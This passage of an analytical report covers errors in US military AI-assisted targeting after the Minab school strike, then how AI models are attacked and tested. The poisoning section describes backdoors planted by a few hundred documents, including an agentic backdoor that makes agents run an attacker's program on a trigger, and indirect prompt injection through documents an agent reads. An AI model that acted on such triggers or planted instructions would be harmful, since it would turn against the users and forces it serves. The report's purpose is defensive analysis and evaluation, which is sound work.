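A record with a recent date can still be wrong, and old imagery isn't always the cause of the error. The New York Times reported that the imagery used for Minab was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. Commercial images had shown the playground a year before that. If both reports are accurate, the old imagery probably showed a school, and either nobody examined it closely or nobody questioned what the building was.

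Next, an analyst checks the data against independent sources by comparing a new satellite image with an old one and looking the place up in public maps and directories. This might take between ten minutes and an hour per site. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a scan of Iranian business listings was enough to find the Minab school. The sources must not derive from the target database, or they will match it even if it is wrong, just as the stock figures matched in the resupply example. This check also misses changes made after the latest image and sources that an enemy has falsified.

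According to Albergotti, US reviewers usually look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and, if something seems odd, ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images. But a reviewer with outdated information sees nothing odd, so has no reason to ask. It would be safer to run the comparison on every target first and have people look at the differences. That uses more computing and needs recent images of every site, which satellites may not be able to supply in the last two days before a war.

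The fourth check covers the links between databases. A permanent connection can take years, as the delays to MARS suggest. Until one exists, an analyst can search each tool by hand for notes about the site, which might take a few minutes per tool. At Minab this would have been the most direct way to find the 2019 note. Searching by coordinates is better than searching by name, because two agencies may use different names for the same building. The search finds only what somebody wrote down. Even after engineers connect the tools, a note can go unread, so a named person should have to accept or reject each correction, and the target record should be marked as disputed until they do.

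Last, if a target's record is too old, the software should block the target from the strike list until someone attaches newer evidence. A block is safer than the warnings that CNN describes, which could be bypassed. The age limit should depend on what the record describes. It might be years for a bridge, months for a building whose use could change, and hours for a mobile launcher.

A block causes no delay when the record is current. If 300 of 1,000 targets have records that are too old and the staff can review 1,000 a day, clearing them takes about seven hours, plus any wait for new images. On the first night of a war, that delay could protect an air-defence battery that is about to fire on pilots. Commanders therefore need a way to override the block, but they should have to give their name and a reason, and someone outside the planning staff should count the overrides. If commanders override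 a third of the blocks, either the age limit is too strict or the database needs repair. The block checks only the age of a record, so it will not catch a recent one that is wrong.

When a wrong record gets through, the staff should search for others with the same problem, such as records of other former military buildings or of other sites with notes in unlinked tools. After a notable strike, analysts normally carry out a detailed third stage of damage assessment, which could start such a search. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered it for Minab by early July, and that Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see the interviews with those involved. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time, but one of CNN's sources disagreed. A search for similar records could start within days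 because it doesn't have to determine who was at fault. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) goes further and argues for a mandatory pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm.

### When targets outnumber reviewers

All of these checks need people, and faster targeting gives the same people more to check. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose 0.5 per cent of target records are wrong, and the staff can review 1,000 records a day and catch 80 per cent of the errors in them. With N records to use in a day, and N at least 1,000:

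wrong records left = 0.005 × (N − 0.8 × 1,000)

Of 1,000 records, five are wrong, and the staff catch four, leaving one error. Of 5,000 records, 25 are wrong, but the staff still review only 1,000. Those contain about five errors, of which the staff catch four, so 21 of the 25 remain. A fivefold increase in targets has therefore produced 21 times as many uncaught errors.

The headquarters could respond in several ways:

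| Change, with 5,000 records to use | Wrong records left |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Reviewers catch every error in the 1,000 records they read | 20 |
| Twice as many reviewers | 17 |
| Review the most suspect records first, so that the 1,000 contain 15 of the 25 errors | 13 |
| Halve the share of wrong records beforehand | 10.5 |
| Spread the review over five days | 5 |

Reading more carefully barely helps, because most of the errors are in records that nobody reads. Starting the review earlier helps most, and this is often possible for fixed sites such as bases, which planners choose well before a war. Reviewing the most suspect records first also helps more than doubling the staff, provided that age or some other warning sign predicts which records are wrong.

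The staff could instead rush through all 5,000 in one day. If they still caught more than 16 per cent of the errors, they would find more than the 21 they would catch by checking a fifth carefully. Nobody has published how quickly the catch rate falls when reviewers hurry.

The real error rate of MIDB isn't public either, and a wrong record doesn't always put civilians in danger. The 80 per cent figure is probably the weakest assumption, because it requires reviewers to have evidence other than the record itself. If they compare a stale entry with copies of itself, they will catch almost no errors however much time they have. Even when the staff can review every target, the example still leaves one error in every 1,000 targets, roughly the number US forces struck on the first day in Iran.

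### Whether AI was to blame

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame human analysts for either missing the new walls or not entering what they knew into the database. They say the naval base was a "deliberate" target, meaning that it was selected in advance and was probably on a list that planners had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Palantir similarly told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data.

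The history of the record supports much of this. The fence went up by 2016, a year before Project Maven began, and the 2019 note did not get through because two databases were not connected. The same mistake could have happened in an entirely manual process. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were at fault, according to the New York Times. But Albergotti wrote in March, before the reports of bypassed warnings and of overreliance on Maven. His sources explain how the error got into the database better than why nobody caught it before the missiles were launched.

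Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, also holds people responsible, but she blames those who designed the decision process and scrapped its safeguards. She argues that AI lets bad data do harm faster and on a larger scale. Officials cited in Bloomberg's investigation likewise listed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes further than these findings. Maven let staff build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours, and some people at Central Command expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab.

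The staff cuts fell on the people whose job was to prevent civilian deaths. Crootof writes that the Pentagon had hired about 166 of them after 2022. Bloomberg reports that Hegseth's orders cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and reduced Central Command's team from ten to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The cuts removed one more chance to catch the error in the site's record, but they can't explain the error itself, which persisted through the years when the teams were at full strength. Ten people would have had about 100 first-day targets each to review, which is feasible over several weeks but not overnight.

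The evidence that haste was a cause is stronger, if CNN's sources are right that commanders bypassed the warnings to save time. The hurry came from the decision to strike so many targets in one day, which Maven made practical. CSIS estimates that the earlier limit was a tenth as many. With that few targets, planners might have left the Minab base for later or examined it more closely, but nobody outside the Pentagon can say which.

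Others conclude that the military needs more AI. Albergotti argues that software could have found the school with an internet search or a closer look at satellite images. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare target data with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person for review. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

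Since the school was in public listings and visible from space, a tool of this kind might well have flagged it. But people bypassed the warnings already in the planners' software, and false alarms would make that more tempting. If, again for illustration, a tool flagged 90 per cent of the 25 wrong records among 5,000, and also 5 per cent of the correct ones, it would produce about 271 flags, of which only 22 or 23 would be for wrong records. The staff from the earlier example could review them all in six and a half hours, leaving about seven wrong records instead of 21. That large improvement would depend on people continuing to check the flags even when eleven out of twelve turn out to be false.

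The record of earlier AI targeting gives less reason for optimism. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Project Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but the detection did not establish who was in it. The ground commander called in a strike, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

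A rise in civilian deaths after the arrival of AI doesn't show that AI caused it, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed. The case also involved a moving vehicle, not an old record, so it is weak evidence of how well a tool that looks for stale data would work. The Pentagon could test such a tool on old copies of records that analysts have since corrected, mixed with records known to be right. It could then count the errors the tool finds and its false alarms.

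## Guard data and models against deliberate manipulation

The wrong record of the Minab school seems to have been an honest mistake. An enemy can plant similar errors on purpose and will choose the records and models where they do the most harm. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) current classification of such attacks, which sorts them by the type of AI, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. A defender mainly needs to know where the manipulation enters, because that determines who can stop it. It can enter through the training data, the sensors, the documents that a language model reads, or the supplier of the model or software.

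### Where manipulation enters

Data poisoning means planting false or manipulated data so that a model trained on it behaves wrongly. Crude poisoning makes the whole model worse, and ordinary accuracy measures usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers only in a few chosen cases, such as one type of vehicle. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a pattern in an image. Models that keep learning from operational data can also be poisoned. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of software that detects attacks on industrial plants. If engineers retrain it on readings that an attacker has falsified, it learns to accept them as normal.

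False inputs, such as decoys, camouflage and spoofed signals that imitate real ones, make a sound model produce errors while it is in use. Many need no access to a computer, because the enemy only has to change what the sensor detects. Saltini, in a commentary for the European Leadership Network, gives a digital example, in which someone alters drone images to hide a mobile missile launcher.

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive the user's request and the documents they should read as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell which parts are instructions. A model may therefore follow an instruction hidden in a supplier's email or a captured report. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never uses the system directly. A chatbot might respond with a misleading summary, but an agent that can send files or edit records could do much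 more damage. The US Army wants AI agents that defend its networks automatically, and *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an Army official who worries that vulnerable agents would give adversaries another target.

Supply-chain tampering happens before the military receives the model or software. Developers often adapt a finished model from another company and add third-party code, and anyone who can alter those files can build in hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted after users trained the model further. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe the worst case, a model that behaves normally in every test but targets allied forces once a trigger appears.

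### What 250 documents can do

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Poisoning would then become harder as models grew, because larger models learn from more text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

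The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at all four model sizes. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned text.

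The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. This may be the more relevant result for armed forces, because they are more likely to fine-tune a commercial model on their own data than to train one from scratch.

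The study is limited because it planted gibberish, an easy behaviour to plant, in models of at most 13 billion parameters, which is small beside today's leading models. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in one experiment further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor. Anthropic adds in its summary that attackers find it harder to get documents into a training set than to write them. It also thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen the poison.

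A follow-up from October 2026 fills two of these gaps. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful action, a command that would run an attacker's program on the user's computer. They then put each model through three stages of clean later training to make it a working agent. They compared two kinds of trigger, ordinary text that occurs naturally on the target's computers and a rare string that an attacker would have to plant where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts:

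| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The rates for a single attempt are lower, but a deployed agent gets many attempts. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples. General ability tests did not reveal the poisoning either, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 per cent on average and the clean one 58.3.

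Hu and colleagues used 100 million tokens of poisoned text (0.1 per cent of 100 billion), about 240 times as much as the 250 documents in the earlier study contained. The largest model still sometimes issued the command with only 500,000 poisoned tokens (0.0005 per cent), which is close to the amount in the earlier study. A few hundred documents' worth of text may therefore be enough to train a model to take a harmful action, though not reliably. Nobody has published such a test on a model as large as those the Pentagon uses.

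### Why a shared model spreads the damage

Maven has more than 100,000 users, so a manipulated vision model could show all of them the same wrong label. They would notice an outage within minutes, but a slight bias can go unnoticed for months because every model makes some mistakes.

Units that share a model can detect manipulation sooner by pooling their error counts. Suppose 20 units share a model that normally misses 10 per cent of enemy launchers, and manipulation raises this to 13 per cent. Each unit confirms ten launchers a day by other means and counts how many the model missed. The staff need about 670 confirmed launchers for a four-in-five chance of detecting the change, with a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm. A unit working alone would take 67 days to confirm that many, and in that time the model would miss about 400 more of the launchers confirmed by all 20 units than usual.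 If the units pooled their counts, they would reach 670 in less than four days.

The staff need an error rate from before the manipulation for comparison. Comparing one unit's error rate with another's would not help, because the model is equally wrong everywhere. Targeted poisoning is even harder to detect from an average. If one launcher type makes up 1 per cent of the vehicles in a test and the model misses every launcher of that type, overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point.

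Models from different companies can learn the same wrong label from a shared dataset, which is one more reason not to treat their agreement as confirmation.

### What has happened in war so far

There seems to be no publicly confirmed wartime case of data poisoning or of a tampered military model. In 2024, the Army official Jennifer Swanson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief* that she did not think the Army's data were poisoned, but worried about poisoning in a war against a near-equal opponent. She was more concerned about the algorithms that inform battlefield decisions than about chatbots. Saltini thinks adversaries are probably already working on such attacks, but cites no case.

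The sceptics can also cite DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its *SABER* describes a programme to test military AI against attack, and states that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model.

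Attackers outside the laboratory often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers checked 4,600 pages the detector was unsure about and found 100 that someone had altered to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than calculating the best change.

The war in Ukraine fits this pattern. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine was building wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. Russian drones spotted the copies and passed on their positions, and Ukrainian officials said the decoys had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles. Ukraine also broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals to send Russian attack drones off course, and some have strayed into Belarus. Russian crews have laid car tyres over the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then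 chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that this makes it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane.

Armies used decoys long before AI. The wooden launchers deceived people watching drone video, and the navigation signals worked against ordinary receivers. Only the tyres reportedly caused problems for AI, and Moore was describing their effect on models in general, not a strike that failed. Still, the examples show that false inputs are cheap and already common, whereas poisoning has been confirmed only in the laboratory. The lack of confirmed cases in the field is limited evidence that none have occurred, because armed forces keep such incidents secret and a good backdoor shows no sign until someone triggers it.

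SABER is meant to replace some of this guesswork with field tests. It is building a red team, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would to find its weaknesses. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work focused too much on the model and too little on the sensors, data links and surroundings. The plan was four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with unmanned ground vehicles and nine months with drones.

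DARPA had published no SABER results by early December 2026. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026), and Kitware (2026) announced in May a two-year contract worth $4 million, so some of the work may continue into 2028. The programme tests vehicles and drones, not decision-support systems, so its results may not apply to a targeting platform such as Maven. Europe is no further ahead. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a German white paper, proposes setting up adversarial testing in 2026–2027 and trials under realistic operational conditions by 2030.

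### The defences, in order

No single measure covers all the points of entry. The six below run roughly from collecting the data to recovering after an attack.

**Provenance and signed data.** Each file should carry a record of its origin and a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The supplier can also publish a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, for the recipient to check on arrival. These checks catch changes made to data or models in storage or in transit. They matter particularly for public datasets that are only lists of web addresses, because someone can replace the pages after the list is published. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), about $60 would have been enough to poison 40,000 images, or 0.01 per cent, of one such dataset of 400 million. But a signature can't show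 that the content is true. A camera will sign a picture of a wooden decoy launcher, and a supplier whose own system is compromised will sign the tampered model.

**Separately held test data.** People outside the development team should collect test cases and keep them from the developers and the supplier. If the test data come from the same source as the training data, both may contain the same false labels, and a poisoned model will pass. A separate set exposes crude poisoning and some targeted poisoning, provided staff check the results for each vehicle type and region as well as the average. It will miss a backdoor unless a test case contains the trigger, as the nearly identical scores in Hu and colleagues' experiment show. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and cite a proof that there is a limit to what any defence can achieve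 when the poison targets a whole subgroup.

**Comparison across different kinds of sensor.** A wooden launcher may look real on camera, but it has no warm engine and reflects radar differently from steel. Checking camera detections against thermal or radar images defeats the cheapest decoys, and comparing satellite navigation with a vehicle's own motion sensors can reveal a spoofed position. This is the most useful defence against the tricks already seen in Ukraine. It fails if the enemy adds heaters and metal reflectors, although each addition makes the decoy more expensive. DARPA expects attackers to try this, and its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells its red team to consider effects on several sensors. The comparison also cannot detect a false database entry, and someone has to decide which sensor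 to trust when two disagree.

**Anomaly detection.** Software can flag training examples, sensor readings or model outputs that differ from the usual pattern. One early method removes a training example if adding it makes the model less accurate. Such filters catch crudely poisoned data and sudden changes, but miss poisoned data that resembles ordinary data. Vassilev and colleagues report that finding such data in a large body of text may be very difficult. They also report that researchers have bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

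Strict filters have a cost, because rare events look like anomalies too. The first pictures of a new enemy launcher will differ from everything in the training data, and a filter may discard them. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, examine this trade-off mathematically. They measured how much worse language models predict clean text as the poisoned share of their training data grows, and found that the damage roughly follows a power law:

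damage ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a

Here C and a are constants fitted to the measurements, and both change with the size of the model and the length of training. Under standard smoothness assumptions a would be 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured value was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues can explain this by assuming that rare examples carry much of the useful information and that the training procedure limits the influence of extreme ones. A tighter limit admits less poison but loses more of the useful information in rare examples. In their model a is below 2, so a filter that removes half the poison removes less than three quarters of the damage. The theory describes a simplified model, and its link to real language models is still a hypothesis.

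**Limits on what a model may do with untrusted text.** Since a language model can't reliably detect hidden instructions, designers should limit what happens if it follows one. Vassilev and colleagues advise treating the model as an untrusted part of the system. A model that reads outside documents should not be able to send messages, change records or issue orders. It can pass a draft to a person, or fill in a form with fixed fields that a separate program checks. Limits like these also contain a backdoored agent, which can't download an attacker's program without internet access.

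Planted documents can manipulate language models that look up documents before answering. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an experiment in which five planted documents per question produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90 per cent of the time. A headquarters should therefore control who can add documents to a shared database, and show users the sources behind each answer. These limits are inconvenient for the Pentagon's Agent Network, which depends on agents that read widely and respond within seconds, because every approval step slows them down.

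The staff should keep **clean restore points**, which are dated, signed copies of each model, its training data and its settings, on a separate system that the daily software can't change. After an attack, they can restore a copy from before the manipulation, which may take hours, while retraining could take weeks. A restore point doesn't reveal the attack, and the restored model lacks anything learned after the copy was made. The staff must also keep copies for longer than it takes to notice a problem. In the launcher example, a unit that checked alone and kept copies for only 30 days would find on day 67 that all its copies were already poisoned.

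## Test whether the models hold up in wartime conditions

A model that nobody has tampered with can still fail in war, because snow, smoke, camouflage and new weapons make the battlefield look different from its training data. A headquarters therefore needs evidence that its models work in the conditions it expects to fight in. The usual way to organise this evidence is an assurance case, which sets out claims about a system, the evidence for them and the argument linking the two.

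*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) explains why an assurance case needs claims, evidence and an argument connecting them. Claims without evidence give people unfounded confidence, and evidence without claims is test data that doesn't help anyone decide. Richard and colleagues worry most about a missing argument, which leaves paperwork that looks complete but doesn't explain why a result from the test range should hold in the field.

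### An assurance case in five steps

Suppose a headquarters wants a vision model to find missile launchers in drone video during a winter campaign. Its staff could build the case as follows:

1. State a narrow claim. "The model is reliable" is too vague to test. A test could refute the claim that "in daylight, without snow or camouflage, the model finds at least 80 per cent of launchers in video from this type of drone".
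2. Test the claim under stated conditions. The staff record the place, season, weather, camera and altitude, the number of launchers, and who collected the video.
3. Argue that the test resembles the field. For every difference between the test and the campaign, the staff either explain why it doesn't matter or narrow the claim. Here the test video contains no snow, so the claim can't cover much of a winter campaign.
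4. Set a date when the evidence expires. Some events should end it sooner, such as a new model version, a new camera or a change in the enemy's camouflage.
5. Name the person who owns the remaining doubt. This officer accepts the risk from whatever the test didn't cover, tells the users about it, and can withdraw the model.

The third step is especially hard for armed forces, because they rarely have the enemy's equipment to test against. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) assesses whether weapons are ready for combat. According to its *Test and Evaluation Resources*, recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated. Rivals also develop new weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated simulations of them.

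### Distribution shift and Maven's accuracy

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it processes in use. Katrina Manson describes one in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms available to the American targeting cell weren't adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The cell gathered more satellite images, pressed Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms, and retrained the algorithms overnight on the column of tanks heading for Kyiv. The algorithms then began to find things. But because retraining changes a model, earlier test results don't automatically apply to the new version.

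An average score can hide how badly a distribution shift would affect a model. Suppose a model finds 90 per cent of vehicles in clear conditions and 30 per cent in snow. If 5 per cent of the test images show snow, it scores 87 per cent overall. In a campaign where 60 per cent of the images show snow, it finds only 54 per cent. The staff can anticipate this drop if they report a separate result for each condition.

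The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Air Force Times, which attributes the figures to Pentagon data, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter summary of the Bloomberg report, adds that the first two figures came from tests, the analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps, and the training data emphasised deserts. Neither account gives the number of images or the rate of false alarms, so the figures don't allow a precise comparison, even for 2024.

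There seems to be no newer public figure for Maven's accuracy. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's image-recognition work in January 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven has helped with objectives that include accuracy that can "meet or exceed" human performance, but gives no number. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, the agency's director measured progress by speed, saying the delay in producing detections had improved by 80 per cent in a year. NGA has also started a pilot programme to accredit vision models. Maven's models have probably improved since 2024, but outsiders can't tell by how much, or whether they still perform as badly in poor weather.

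SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026*, a think-tank report, argues that the technology has matured but military institutions lag behind. It calls two uses of computer vision proven: detecting changes over wide areas and monitoring objects over time. The technology could still perform poorly on a battlefield where the enemy hides. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. He thinks it works for large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. The same claim could therefore be true of Iran's fixed bases and false of the Ukrainian front.

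A model's confidence score cannot replace testing. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior officer on the Air Force's intelligence staff, attributed the errors to training on the wrong data. Staff can check a model for overconfidence by counting how many of the detections it marked as 90 per cent certain were correct.

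### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose testers run 300 independent trials and the model never fails. If it fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9 per cent. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time would therefore pass all 300 trials slightly less than one time in twenty. The testers can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, but not that it is zero.

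A failure rate just under 1 per cent would still allow almost ten errors among the roughly 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one of the 300 trials failed, they could claim only that the rate is below about 1.6 per cent.

The trials must also be independent. If the testers run 30 scenarios ten times each, and the model always does equally well or badly on the same scenario, the 300 runs count as only 30 independent trials. Even with no failures, the testers could then claim only that the failure rate is below 9.5 per cent. Independence is harder to achieve with agents because many store memories of earlier work. Testers can wipe the memory between trials, but they would then be testing the agent without the weeks of memory it will have in the field.

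Agents also work in steps. An agent planning a strike might look up the target, check the weather, find an aircraft and choose a weapon. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 98 per cent of the time, all ten will succeed about 82 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰). With twenty steps, the figure falls to 67 per cent. For all ten steps to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each must succeed about 99.5 per cent of the time.

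This calculation assumes that each step works as well in the chain as it did when tested alone, and that nobody corrects mistakes between steps. If a check after each step caught and repaired half of the errors, the success rate for ten steps would rise from 82 to 90 per cent. But an early error can also produce inputs that were not covered when the later steps were tested. Measuring the actual success rate therefore requires testing the whole chain.

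### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has published more about its tests of AI planning tools than about Maven's accuracy. It calls these tests Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* describes the first, a two-week event in Las Vegas in April 2025 where software developers worked alongside military crews. Two more followed that year.

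The second sprint dealt with choosing the best available weapon for a target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), six industry teams and one military team first watched crews work without machine help, then built and revised their tools. The final demonstrations compared crews with and without the tools on speed, number of options and quality. The third sprint dealt with larger plans, such as how a bomber should approach and what support it needs. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) reports that this sprint also had seven teams, with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

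| Sprint in 2025 | People alone | AI tools | Quality of the AI plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (April) | Not published | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| Second (July) | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about 8 seconds | On par with people, but not all workable |
| Third (September) | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans valid | Under one minute | 97% valid for the best tools |

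Some of these figures come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), in which Major General Robert Claude describes the errors in the second sprint. They were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. A planner needs more expertise and time to find a mistake like this than to spot an absurd plan. Claude said that two weeks of coding left no time to build in all the checks, and that a tool for real use would take longer.

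In the second sprint, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, but this number is weak evidence that their tools are reliable. A person checking 6,000 solutions in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. The solutions are also not independent trials, because there are about 300 for each problem. Even if a tool solved 20 separate problems without a failure, this would support only a claim that its failure rate is below 14 per cent.

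One of the tools in that sprint gave valid recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and the Air Force says a single change to the algorithm would have raised the rate above 90 per cent. That's plausible, but a corrected algorithm needs a new test on problems its developers haven't seen.

The 97 per cent from the third sprint is the strongest published result and would be a large improvement on the crews' 48 per cent. But it applies only to the best tools, and selecting those after a test tends to overstate how well they will do next time. Henley doesn't give the number of plans. If the figure meant 32 valid plans out of 33, for instance, the true rate could be as low as 84 per cent. The organisers also saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant outputs). Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with the subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests.

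The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people announced its effects, such as an airfield closure. The second sprint's published example of an error involved weather, so the third sprint may not have tested the tools on a kind of problem they had previously got wrong. An assurance case based on the third sprint should exclude bad weather from its claim until another test covers it.

The series has continued with a two-week event in which a Space Force officer led a crew working with Air Force battle managers, as Edwards (2026) reports in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. The Air Force's research laboratory found that operators in both services face similar demands when they sort large amounts of data under time pressure. This is some reason to expect a tool to help both services, but it could still make more errors with space data than with air data.

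### Why agents are harder to test

Richard and colleagues looked for the assumptions behind existing military tests. They screened 26 public documents, mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. These cover everything from tests of single components to monitoring after deployment. They also interviewed a dozen specialists. Eight assumptions recur in the practices, and agents weaken all of them:

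| What the tests assume | What an agent may do instead |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so one example can represent many | Invent actions that fit no class |
| Testers know what inputs the system will receive | Choose its own sources while it runs |
| The list of connected systems is fixed | Gain new tools and databases after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent | Carry errors and memories forward |
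| Results stay valid until somebody changes the system | Change its behaviour as its memory grows |
| The goal stays the same | Reorder its priorities |
| Parts that pass alone still work when combined | Misread free text from another agent |
| A person can supervise the system | Act too fast, or too opaquely, for anyone to intervene |

The fifth assumption explains why configuration control, the practice of retesting software when its version changes, isn't enough. An agent's memory, and therefore its behaviour, can change while its version number stays the same.

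Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control". They propose ten narrower claims that testing could support once the methods mature:

| Narrow claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The agent can be trusted in one defined role and setting | Scenarios sampled from a written description of that setting |
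| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind an acceptable answer | A review of every step, not just the result |
| Software checks the most serious actions against rules before they happen | Tests of a separate program that blocks forbidden actions |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Many runs from an identical starting point |
| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Replays of recorded runs, and runs with altered memory |
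| Corrections reach the whole system in time for the mission | Tests of whether old facts survive a correction |
| A team of agents works as tests of its members suggest, or testers can explain the difference | Tests of the whole team in several arrangements |
| Testers can observe what agents pass to each other | Deliberately distorted messages |
| Testers can trace a failure to its source and see how errors spread | Known faults planted where one agent hands over to another |
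| Testers can detect abilities or goals that appear only in a team | Long-term monitoring of the team's behaviour |

The review cites an experiment that shows why the whole team needs testing. Two AI models each produced unsafe outputs less than 3 per cent of the time when researchers attacked them separately, but an attacker who combined them succeeded 43 per cent of the time. The models weren't part of a command system, so these rates won't carry over to one.

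Reviewing every step takes a lot of labour, so developers often use another AI model as a judge. But in one study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions increased the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend using AI judges to explore and sort test results, not to certify a system.

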